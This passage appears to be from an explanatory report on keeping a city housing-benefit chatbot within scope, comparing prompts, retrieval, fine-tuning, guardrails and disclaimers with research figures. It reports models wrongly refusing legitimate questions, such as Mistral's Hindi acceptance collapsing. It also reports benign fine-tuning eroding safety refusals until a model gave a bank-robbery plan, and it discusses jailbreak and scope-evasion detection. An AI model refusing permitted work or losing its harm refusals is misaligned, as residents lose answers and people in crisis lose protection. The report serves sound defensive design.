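| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 71.4 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 63.8 | 51.2 | 57.5 |

Llama-3.3 gained 41 points, a large gain for a method that adds only a few dozen tokens to each question. It refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and accepted in-scope questions about as often as before.

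The same reminder made other models refuse legitimate questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%, which would turn away more than 42,000 residents a month at the city's traffic. Mistral gained almost 9 points in English, but in Hindi its acceptance rate dropped from 67% to 19%. A city that tested the reminder only in English would miss the drop in Hindi unless residents complained.

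Lei and colleagues' reminder also required the model to start its reply with a yes or no on whether it would answer. Having to decide before writing could account for some of the improvement, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the reminder itself. A yes-or-no decision also suits the paracetamol question better than the eviction question, which needs a partial answer. The city might instead append, "Check this message against your scope rules. Answer only the part about housing benefit and refer the resident for the rest." That wording would need its own test in every language that residents use.

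### Answering only from supplied documents

The third method is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system searches the deployer's documents for passages related to the question and attaches them to the message. The system prompt includes an instruction to answer only from these passages. The city would have to build the search, keep its documents up to date and pay for the extra text that the model reads. It would probably do this anyway, because the model needs the current benefit rules to answer legitimate questions.

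An assistant given only housing documents can still answer questions on other subjects, because the model keeps what it learned in its original training, including a great deal of law and medicine. It may draw on that knowledge when the documents fall short. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 227 cases in which the supplied documents were on the right subject but lacked the answer, so the correct response was to decline. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, declining in 42.7% of cases, while the weakest model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, declined in 6.6%.

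Only two of the 13 models declined significantly more often when the request included explicit instructions for handling gaps in the documents. Miao and colleagues used one set of cases with the instructions and a different set without them, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports the opposite fault. When every retrieved document was irrelevant, models tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly. This would often be the right behaviour for the city, although it is a defect in a general assistant.

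The two findings are compatible if the effect of document grounding depends on how closely the documents resemble the question. A search of housing documents for a child's dose of paracetamol will return nothing relevant, which may lead the model to decline. A search for the eviction settlement will return pages on arrears, moving out and court orders. The model may use these to answer, although none of them covers whether to sign. If this explanation is right, document grounding helps least with the requests that are hardest to recognise as out of scope, but neither study tested it directly.

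When this method fails, the reply looks more trustworthy than when a prompt alone fails. It may give two accurate sentences from the city's pages with a link to the source, then add legal advice that no document supports. The city can make this easier to detect by requiring a source for every statement and having staff check a sample. The assistant may also decline a question and then answer it anyway. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, puts such replies in a separate "hedge" category because a simple count of refusals would misclassify them. The search can also miss the right page, and the assistant then turns away a legitimate question.

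Deployers can supplement the documents with other controls. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. The assistant tells users when the documentation does not cover their question and directs them to other resources or staff. Its builders also added a separate classifier that rejects clearly unrelated messages before the search.

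### Training the model to decline

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on example requests and answers, which changes the model itself. The city would need a model it can train, several hundred or more examples, and people who can run and evaluate the training. It would have to repeat the work whenever it adopted a new model, and perhaps whenever the scope changed.

A model can be trained to follow whatever scope its system prompt sets. Sreedhar and colleagues produced 1,080 artificial conversations, each with a detailed system prompt, and inserted off-topic questions that the assistant should decline. They trained a 43-billion-parameter model on conversations from fields other than banking, then tested it on banking. Its recall on machine-written off-topic questions rose from 23% to 99%.

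The researchers then asked two specialists in dialogue systems to write harder questions for 20 of the banking conversations. Recall on these was 10% before training and 75% after it. GPT-4 Turbo, without any special training, had a recall of 74% on the machine-written questions and 53% on the human-written ones. After an assistant confirms a flight to Miami, for example, a request for a book recommendation is an obvious change of subject, while a question about the best beaches near Miami follows naturally. The human-written questions were more often like the one about beaches, which is also closer to what residents would ask.

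A second version of the model, trained on conversations written by a different model, caught 95% of the human-written questions. But it turned away 3.3% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.5% for the first version. With the city's traffic, the second version would catch about 400 more out-of-scope requests a month and turn away about 2,700 more residents with ordinary questions.

The other approach trains a model for one fixed scope. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to do this on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the permitted tasks involved classifying and writing text, and the training examples of forbidden requests came from mathematics and programming. The researchers then tested the models on forbidden requests from those two fields and on kinds of forbidden request that were absent from the training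 data.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Familiar forbidden requests refused | Unfamiliar forbidden requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |

*Preference training* shows the model a better and a worse answer to each request. *Circuit breakers* alter the model's internal activity on forbidden requests so that it can no longer answer them normally, while leaving its activity on permitted requests nearly unchanged.

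Ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated false refusals and worked well on familiar subjects, but the trained model refused fewer unfamiliar requests than the same model with only a prompt. The results varied widely between tasks. When the permitted and forbidden tasks were swapped, fine-tuning did better than the prompt on unfamiliar requests too (52% against 28%). Even so, a city that trained its assistant to decline questions about evictions, medicines and investments could not assume it would also decline those about immigration or child custody.

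Yunis and colleagues found that the variety of training examples matters more than the number. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples, and fine-tuning became the best method once the forbidden examples covered many kinds of task. Circuit breakers handled narrow training data better but were hard to tune. They also disrupt the answer instead of composing a polite refusal, so the city would still need a way to show the resident a referral.

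Training a model to stay within its scope can also make it worse at doing so. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 examples, half in scope and half out of scope, for ten assistants. The score of Gemma-3 (27B) fell from 63.8 to 58.2. A small Qwen-3 model refused 60% of plain off-topic questions before training but only 3% afterwards, although half of its training examples were refusals. One possible cause is that the researchers generated the in-scope answers without a system prompt, which may have taught the models to disregard system prompts. In contrast, the conversations that Sreedhar and colleagues used tied each refusal to a detailed prompt.

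*Activation steering*, a less common alternative, adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. In trials by Lei and colleagues with three models and two assistants, it raised scores by 3 to 17 points, but each combination of model and assistant needed its own search for suitable settings. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies a similar technique to models that read images as well as text. Like the circuit-breaker method, activation steering requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services do not normally give.

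### How training can weaken existing refusals

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a robbery. Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can weaken these refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that this could happen even with ordinary, harmless training data.

Fine-tuning on harmless data still weakens refusals in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 versions of eight chat models by fine-tuning them on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1 (8B) originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After brief fine-tuning on 1,600 general instructions with helpful answers, it gave a plan for robbing a bank.

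The type of training data made a large difference. General instructions with answers weakened refusals in most of the models, while school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. A city's training data would probably look more like the first type, since call-centre records consist largely of varied requests followed by helpful replies. Results also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point, usually by a few points but in one case by 26. The city would therefore have to test the exact version it planned to release.

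Cao and colleagues also looked at what had changed inside the models. They fitted a simple statistical detector to each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the detector worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. Just before the start of the answer, however, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones than they had in the original models, and this shift was largest in the models that had lost the most refusals. The models still had the information needed to recognise a harmful request, but it had less influence on the answer. This suggests that repairs should focus on how recognising a harmful request leads to refusing it.

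Medical fine-tuning has had mixed effects on safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions weakened refusals in Llama-3.1 (8B), while Cao and colleagues obtained a more reassuring result with similar data. The training method it proposes preserved more of the refusals but slightly reduced performance on the new task. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their general counterparts, while UltraMedical was safer.

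All these tests used harmful requests, and a model that stops refusing some of them might still decline to give legal advice. But people in crisis will sometimes use the housing assistant, and the developer's training against helping with self-harm is one of their protections. If the city fine-tunes a model to stick to housing benefit, it should test the model on the same harmful requests before and after training, and reject any version that complies with more of them.

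For most deployers in the city's position, a stronger model with a carefully tested prompt is a better first step than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes more sense for an organisation that must run a small model on its own computers, perhaps because residents' messages cannot leave its network. In tests by Sreedhar and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught 16% of the human-written off-topic questions before scope training and 81% after it.

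## Adding guardrails that check questions and answers

A guardrail is separate from the model that writes the answers, so the city can add, tighten or replace one without retraining anything. Unlike a system prompt, it can also block what it flags, for example by keeping the paracetamol question from reaching the model.

### Four kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrails are keyword and pattern rules, which GOV.UK Chat uses to keep out personal data. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that Britain's technology department (DSIT) published in October 2025, the system rejects any question containing a phone number, email address or card number and tells the user. This works because email addresses, for example, have a predictable form, unlike requests for legal advice. A rule that flagged the word "eviction" would block legitimate questions about benefits during an eviction, yet it would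 miss "He'll drop it if I'm out by the 30th. Good deal?" Pattern rules are better suited to detecting the emergency triggers on the clinicians' list, or to finding a dose such as "5 ml" in an answer.

A second kind of guardrail measures similarity of meaning. It uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The guardrail compares the embedding of the resident's message with the embedding of the system prompt or of stored example questions, and flags messages that are too far away. This is fast and needs little computation, but it may miss the eviction settlement question, which is close in meaning to many questions the assistant should answer.

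A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which messages to flag. Some classifiers, including Llama Guard, work from a fixed list of hazards that won't match the city's scope policy. Others learn to compare a message with whatever system prompt the deployer supplies.

The fourth kind is a second language model that checks whether a message or answer breaks a written policy. The city can change the rules by editing the policy, but each check is slower and costs more.

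### What input and output checks can detect

An input check can act before the model starts to answer, which matters most in an emergency. But it has to predict whether the answer will be a problem. The eviction question looks risky, but blocking it could prevent a well-prompted model from answering exactly as the policy requires.

An output check examines what the model wrote, so it can pass the proper reply to the eviction question and stop one that recommends signing. It can also catch advice that the model volunteers in reply to an ordinary question. But it can't act until there is an answer to check, and it needs to see the question too. "Yes, I would" contains no legal language, but it is legal advice when the question was "Should I sign?" *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a guardrail's policy as a function of the output alone, and a policy of that kind could miss such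 an answer.

Some answers decline to give advice and then give part of it anyway, so scoring answers on a scale can be more useful than passing or failing them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses a judging scale from 0 to 5, on which 3 means a refusal that still includes some actionable details. The city could send such answers back to be rewritten instead of discarding them.

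### The GovTech detector, step by step

Chua and colleagues work mainly at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They designed their off-topic detector for deployers that, like the city before launch, have no real user messages yet.

They first described the problem in words, defining what counts as off-topic and listing difficult cases, such as very short or vague messages, messages in several languages and deliberate attempts to get around the scope.

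GPT-4o then wrote more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages. The researchers varied the subject and style of the system prompts, the complexity of the messages, and the random words and settings they gave the model. They asked for on-topic and off-topic messages separately, so every pair came with a label.

They used part of this data to train two small classifiers. The *bi-encoder* converts the system prompt and the message into separate embeddings, which additional trained layers then compare. The *cross-encoder* reads the prompt and the message together as one text. Both classifiers output an off-topic score from 0 to 1.

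The last step is to choose a threshold. GovTech has used the detector internally since September 2024, and Chua and colleagues report that thresholds there typically fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

The table shows results on 17,201 synthetic pairs. The last column is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of on-topic messages that the method flagged. It is calculated from the other two columns, assuming equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages. A false alarm becomes a false refusal only if the system rejects the message.

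| Method | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 99% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4o Mini as a separate judge, without examples | 95% | 99% | 5% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to refuse, no guardrail | 94% | 97% | 6% |
| Similarity to six labelled examples | 94% | 63% | 4% |
| Similarity to the system prompt | 97% | 42% | 1% |
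| Cross-encoder before fine-tuning | 53% | 93% | 82% |

GPT-4o caught 97% of the off-topic messages with a prompt alone, so the detector's main advantage over prompting was fewer false alarms. On the city's 98,000 legitimate questions, a 6% false-alarm rate would mean about 6,000 false alarms a month, compared with about 1,000 for the cross-encoder. Either version of the detector took only about 0.03 seconds per message on a Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor.

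### Results on other data

The same model wrote both the training and test pairs, which makes the test easier than real use. When Llama 3.1 wrote the test pairs instead, recall fell to 94% for the cross-encoder and 90% for the bi-encoder.

The researchers also took harmful requests from four other datasets and paired them with randomly chosen system prompts. A good detector should flag nearly all of these as off-topic.

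| Source of the harmful requests | Cross-encoder recall | Bi-encoder recall |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 68% | 82% |
| HarmBench | 83% | 99% |
| TrustLLM | 78% | 97% |
| Localised harmful requests | 74% | 86% |

The cross-encoder scored better on GPT-4o's synthetic pairs but worse on all four outside datasets. A city that chose between the two on the synthetic results alone could easily have picked the wrong one. Even the outside datasets are a weak test of the eviction question, because a harmful request paired with a random assistant usually has nothing to do with the assistant's subject.

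Messages from real users can be much harder to classify. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested off-topic guardrails on 200 real queries to a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. People had labelled 154 as acceptable and 46 as off-topic, so a guardrail that passed every query would be right 77% of the time.

Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, had exactly that accuracy before training. GPT-5.2, working from a prompt, reached 72%, and its scores imply that it caught only about 2 of the 46 off-topic queries. The best guardrail was a version of Gemma trained on 250 real queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones. Its scores imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 acceptable queries. With the same error rates, the housing assistant would miss half of the out-of-scope requests and raise about 15,000 false alarms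 a month.

The test was small and covered only one chatbot. Another language model had written GPT-5.2's prompt, so a carefully tested prompt might do better. Still, recall was 99% on synthetic messages and about 48% on real ones, which is too large a gap for the city to rely on synthetic results.

Better synthetic data can close some of the gap. Lakara and colleagues had one model write off-topic queries and another try to tell them from real ones, then used the second model's explanations to revise the first model's instructions. Training on the resulting queries gave a macro F1 (a score that counts both classes equally) of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for queries generated in a single pass without this feedback.

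### Guardrails that read a written policy

A single off-topic score is a poor fit for the city's eviction rule because the rule permits one kind of answer to a housing question and forbids another. Guardrails that read a policy can apply such a rule directly. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the bank Capital One that checks a message against each rule in a list. It can write out its reasoning for every rule, for none, or only for the rules it classifies as difficult.

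They compared it with other guardrails, using policies they had excluded from its training. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the times are averages on four A100 processors, which are far more powerful than the T4.

| Guardrail | F1 on unseen policies | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.7 | 0.8 |
| DynaGuard (8B), no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.3 |
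| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 (26B), a general model | 88.8 | 3.9 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on difficult rules | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B), low reasoning | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every rule | 88.2 | 11.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B), high reasoning | 77.7 | 63.0 |

More reasoning did not reliably improve the guardrails' verdicts. AdaGuard gained less than two points from it, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard did much worse at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. A general-purpose model had the best score.

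The policies in this test came from public safety datasets, whereas many out-of-scope requests are harmless by ordinary standards. This difference may matter, because *LPG* (2026) reports that guardrails that reason freely tend to give the policy little attention and fall back on the ideas of safety they learned in training. Such a guardrail might pass the paracetamol question because it looks harmless, even though the city's policy forbids answering it.

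*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested policy-reading guardrails on 1,000 artificial conversations in ten fields, including specialised advice. Each model received a conversation and a policy and had to list every rule the chatbot had broken. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the rules in invented terminology. The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right across all ten fields.

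| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (120B), whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (120B), one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This is a strict measure, since one wrong verdict among 16 rules makes the whole list count as wrong, and the city may only need to know whether an answer broke any rule. The results on exceptions are more informative. GPT-OSS-Safeguard nearly always failed when it had to work out which exceptions applied to which rules. It did far better when given one rule at a time with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered. A city using a specialised guardrail model should therefore write each rule together with its exceptions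 and check each rule separately, if the extra calls are practical.

Zhang and colleagues also examined a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes on independent rules. In one conversation, the policy forbade the chatbot from suggesting that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. The chatbot said that some people might argue this but that most academic guidelines rule it out, and GPT-5.5 counted the reply as a violation. The main cause of error, found in 54% of the sampled mistakes, was matching words like this without checking who held the view or whether the chatbot rejected it. The housing assistant's proper reply, "I can't tell you whether to sign the agreement", could set off the same false alarm.

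### GOV.UK Chat's guardrails

GOV.UK Chat uses pattern rules to check each question for personal data, then a language model to judge whether the question is a *jailbreak*, a deliberate attempt to make the system produce something it shouldn't. A question router, also a language model, then chooses a response strategy from a fixed set. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* explains that the router treats requests for advice as a separate category so that the system can offer these users a constructive next step.

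After the system generates an answer, another model call checks it against a numbered list of rules. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* says this call returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules that the answer broke, such as "3, 4". The rules include ones on personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal. According to DSIT, the output check also filters for any advice in the answer.

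The team considered making a separate call for each rule, which *Output guardrails* describes as more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. The team chose a single call and accepted the risk that a complex prompt might fail. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that checking all the rules at once makes a strong model only slightly less accurate overall. Averaged over the three levels of difficulty, GPT-5.5 was exactly right 34.9% of the time when given the whole policy and 37.1% when given one rule at a time.

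The published evaluation covers only part of this arrangement. The team has a tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, for testing each component separately. DSIT's record mentions precision and recall for the components that classify questions but gives no figures. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the main public result, which is that the guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in two pilots. With no failures in 508 independent attempts, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.6%. That is a good result against deliberate attacks, but it doesn't show how often the system gives advice to someone who simply asks for it.

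In the same pilots, the system answered 88% of in-scope questions. Not all of the remaining 12% count as false refusals by the guardrails, because some questions were ambiguous or the guidance may not have covered them.

As with New York's MyCity chatbot, scope checks do not prevent errors on permitted subjects. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, reports that the tax expert Dan Neidle found misleading answers from GOV.UK Chat about childcare thresholds and capital gains tax, both within its scope.

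### How rare requests affect the threshold

The city's example guardrail, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, has a precision of about 65%, but that figure depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. If *b* is their share of all messages, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose a clearer notice on the city's website cuts the number of out-of-scope requests from 2,000 to 200 per 100,000. The same guardrail now correctly flags 180 of them, along with 998 legitimate questions. Precision falls to 15%, although the guardrail's error rates have not changed. The table compares this guardrail setting with a looser and a stricter one, using illustrative error rates.

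| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2,000 requests | Precision at 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 0.1% | 93% | 58% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 65% | 15% |
| Strict | 95% | 3% | 39% | 6% |

The number of false alarms added per extra catch is often more useful than precision for choosing a setting. With 2,000 out-of-scope requests, moving from loose to middle catches 400 more of them and adds 882 false alarms, or about two per extra catch. Moving from middle to strict adds about 20 per extra catch. With only 200 out-of-scope requests, the first move adds about 22 false alarms per extra catch and the second about 200. The city has to decide how many residents it is willing to inconvenience to prevent one answer about a legal case or a child's medicine.

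Base rates also change what a detector's score means. Chua and colleagues found that their cross-encoder's scores were well *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 60% of the messages scoring 0.6 were off-topic. But half of their test messages were off-topic, compared with 2% of the city's. If the city's messages otherwise resembled the synthetic ones, the city would have to divide the odds implied by each score by 49. A score of 0.6 implies odds of 1.5 to 1 in the balanced data but about 0.03 to 1 in the city's traffic, so only about 3% of messages with that score would be out of scope. A message would need a score of 0.98 to be as likely to be out of scope as not.

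A threshold of 0.5 may still work well if nearly all legitimate messages score close to zero. The city should choose the threshold by counting errors on its own traffic, because the score by itself is misleading.

### Blocking and redirecting

The threshold can also be stricter if the system redirects flagged messages instead of blocking them. When the system blocks messages, every false alarm denies a resident an answer. To redirect a message, the guardrail can add a reminder to the model's instructions that it should answer only the part about housing benefit and give a referral for the rest. A resident whose legitimate question is flagged then still gets an answer, perhaps with an unnecessary referral.

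The city could combine the two by blocking messages with very high scores, redirecting those in the middle and passing the rest. The paracetamol question would probably get the fixed refusal and the pharmacist's details. The eviction question would get a partial answer, which the output check would examine. That check matters more for redirected messages than for blocked ones, because redirecting relies on the model to follow the reminder.

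A second, slower check can also be run on flagged messages. Chua and colleagues suggest running the bi-encoder first and the cross-encoder only on uncertain cases. Suppose a policy-reading model re-examines the city's 2,780 flagged messages, confirms 95% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the false alarms. That leaves 1,710 correct flags and 98 false ones, for a precision of 95%. Recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, and fewer than 3% of messages need the second check. This assumes the second model does as well on messages the first misclassified as on others, which may be optimistic.

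Emergencies call for a different balance. In the AI Engineer talk *Guardrails First* (2026), Rashi Agrawal of the health company Hinge Health describes a system that runs ordinary code before the model on every turn. If the code detects an emergency, it directs the person to emergency or crisis services, and the message never reaches the conversational model. Agrawal does not explain how the code recognises an emergency, which is the difficult part.

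If 20 of the city's 100,000 messages described an emergency, a trigger list with 95% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate would flag 19 of them and about 500 other messages, giving a precision below 4%. That would be unacceptable if the system blocked flagged messages, but the harm is small if the system shows the emergency number first and lets residents who don't need it continue with their question.

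### Conversations that drift out of scope

A resident may bring up the eviction settlement gradually. They ask when the benefit stops after a move, then mention that the landlord wants them out by the 30th, and then that the landlord will drop the court case in return. Finally they ask, "So what would you do?" That last message contains nothing about law or housing, so a check that reads it alone has little evidence that the question is out of scope.

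The GovTech detector has this limitation because it compares a single message with the system prompt. The city could include the previous few turns in the check, or have a model rewrite the latest message as a complete question, such as "Should I accept my landlord's offer to drop the eviction case if I move out?" Rewriting lets the city keep a single-message detector, but the detector will miss the request if the rewrite omits an important detail. The output check should also include the earlier turns, because an answer like "I'd take it" is also hard to classify on its own.

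More context can also cause false alarms. If the resident asked about the settlement earlier and now wants to know which form to send, a guardrail that reads the whole conversation may react to the old question. Its instructions should tell it to judge only the latest message or answer and to use the earlier turns to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues found the word-matching errors in conversations averaging about 13 turns, so this instruction needs testing.

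The checks still have to run on every turn, because OffTopicEval showed that one out-of-scope answer can make a model much more likely to give another. But false alarms accumulate over a long conversation. If each legitimate message has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm and errors are independent, someone who asks ten legitimate questions has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰). This is another reason to redirect uncertain messages instead of blocking them.

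### Other languages and delay

Chua and colleagues tested mainly in English. Their synthetic data included some messages in other languages, but the bi-encoder starts from an English embedding model. The city therefore needs to measure recall and false-alarm rates separately for each language that residents commonly use. If the detector performs poorly in one of them, the city could translate messages before checking them, train on examples in that language, or use a multilingual model as the judge. Translation can introduce errors, which might make a legitimate question look like a request for advice. Pattern rules also need a version for each language, since an English list of emergency phrases won't catch a parent's message in Polish.

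Every check that uses a language model also makes users wait longer. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and the Government Digital Service found that users were more satisfied when it simulated faster replies. A judge that takes eight seconds could nearly double that wait, while a 0.03-second classifier would add no noticeable delay.

The city can hide the delay of an input check by running it while the model starts on the answer, then discarding the answer if the check flags the message. The city would pay for some answers that nobody sees, and the emergency triggers should still run first. The delay of an output check is harder to hide because the check normally needs the complete answer. Many chatbots *stream* their answers, showing the first words while the model writes the rest. GOV.UK Chat's users liked this in tests, but the team would have to redesign some of its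 guardrails to offer it. The housing assistant could check each sentence before displaying it, but a sentence that looks harmless may become advice when the next one appears, and by then the resident has read it.

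## Whether general disclaimers change what users do

If out-of-scope advice gets past the model's instructions and the guardrails, only a user warning can still prevent harm. The simplest warning is a general disclaimer, fixed text shown with every answer, such as "This assistant can make mistakes. It does not give legal or medical advice." The city can add one in minutes, but the evidence that disclaimers change what people do is limited and mixed.

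### The steps a warning must complete

Researchers who study warnings, such as those on medicine labels, commonly divide the response into steps. The user has to notice the warning, understand it, believe that it applies to them and act on it. Suppose the housing assistant tells the resident with the eviction settlement to sign, and the disclaimer appears below in small grey type. The resident may never read it, or may read it without realising that "legal advice" covers the question they just asked. They may understand the disclaimer and still trust this answer because it mentions their landlord and the 30th. Even a resident who decides to check may find that the legal-aid office has no appointment before the deadline.

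The losses at each step compound. If 50% of residents notice the disclaimer, 80% of those understand it, 40% of those think it applies to their answer and 50% of those act on it, the disclaimer affects 8% of residents. If every resident noticed it, it would still affect only 16%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why making a warning more prominent may help less than expected.

To act on a warning, users also need to know what to do instead, and a disclaimer such as "This assistant can make mistakes" does not include that information. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) cites a review of fear-based warnings by Ruiter and colleagues, which found that showing people an effective action and convincing them that they can take it matters more than frightening them.

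### Trust, scepticism, checking and reliance

Studies of disclaimers measure different outcomes. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an answer needs checking (*scepticism*), *checking* it and acting on it (*reliance*). A fourth outcome is *trust*, a general attitude towards a system or what it produces. A person may also check an answer against another source and still miss the error.

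| Outcome | The resident with the eviction settlement | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Thinks the city's assistant is dependable | Ratings of credibility |
| Scepticism | Suspects that "you should sign" may be wrong | A question straight after the answer about whether it needs checking |
| Checking | Calls legal aid or reads a tenants' guide | A record of calls made or pages opened |
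| Reliance | Signs | The final decision |

Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and advice. All 18 examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two scepticism. Researchers therefore often cannot tell which step failed when a warning does not change decisions.

In one study in the review, by Spearing and colleagues, a message that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before. Measuring only trust would have made the message look effective.

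### Effects on trust

*Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports three experiments conducted with Joachim Kimmerle, which also appeared as *Always Check Important Information!*. Participants read a short notice about AI text generation and then rated an article supposedly written by an AI, alone or with a human. Some notices only defined the technology, while others described its strengths or its limitations, such as language models' lack of real understanding.

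The first experiment, in November 2021, had 341 German-speaking participants and used articles about climate change. People who had read about the technology's limitations found the articles about as credible as did people who had read about its strengths. For a neutrally worded article, the averages were 5.65 and 5.90 on a seven-point scale, and the overall difference between the two notices was not statistically significant. Emotive wording had a much larger effect, lowering an article's credibility by almost a full point.

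In the second experiment, 409 Americans read an article about the harm done by fat-shaming. The notice about limitations lowered the source's credibility when the byline named only an AI, but not when the byline added that a human had checked and revised the text. The notice had no clear effect on the article's credibility.

The third experiment, with 512 German-speaking participants in August 2024, included a group that saw no notice. This group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the basic definition. Describing the technology's limitations did not make the article less credible either.

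Many participants could not recall what the notice had told them. In the third experiment, 154 of the 665 people who had passed the other checks failed a recall test given straight after the notice. In the first, Henestrosa excluded 284 of 657 recruits for misidentifying the notice's emphasis, although some of them had understandably read a plain definition of AI as praise. Most of the effects were small or absent, even though these exclusions should have favoured the disclaimers by keeping only people who had noticed and remembered them.

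A German experiment in October 2023 used a setting closer to a real chatbot. The 508 adult participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then saw a chatbot conversation about it. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Their existing attitudes towards chatbots had a large effect on both. More than half of the participants failed a check on what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding them did not change the result.

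None of these four experiments deliberately gave people a wrong answer or asked them to make a decision of their own. The sunscreen information was correct, so a disclaimer that made people reject it would have done harm. The results suggest that general disclaimers rarely change attitudes, but they provide little evidence about whether a disclaimer would stop someone from following bad advice.

### Effects on following advice

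*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports the best test of reliance. The researchers recruited 400 American crowdworkers and asked each to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice and assigned it at random.

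A quarter of the participants saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice, and another quarter saw the same advice without it. The disclaimer began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", and said that the chatbot might lack information about the user's situation. The other two groups tested highlighted text and hidden answers, which warn users more specifically and add friction.

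Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer, since nobody can show reliance by agreeing with what they already thought. They calculated three measures:

- relative reliance on the model = helpful advice followed / all helpful advice
- relative self-reliance = unhelpful advice set aside / all unhelpful advice
- appropriate reliance ratio = relative reliance on the model / (1 − relative self-reliance)

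The ratio compares how often people follow helpful and unhelpful advice, and higher values are better. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often and so cannot tell them apart.

For the LSAT questions, following the advice meant switching to the suggested answer. For the jars, Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advised number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advised number − first estimate)

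A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The researchers repeated the analysis with three thresholds for what counts as following the advice. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result without the disclaimer and then with it, and *p* refers to the change in the ratio.

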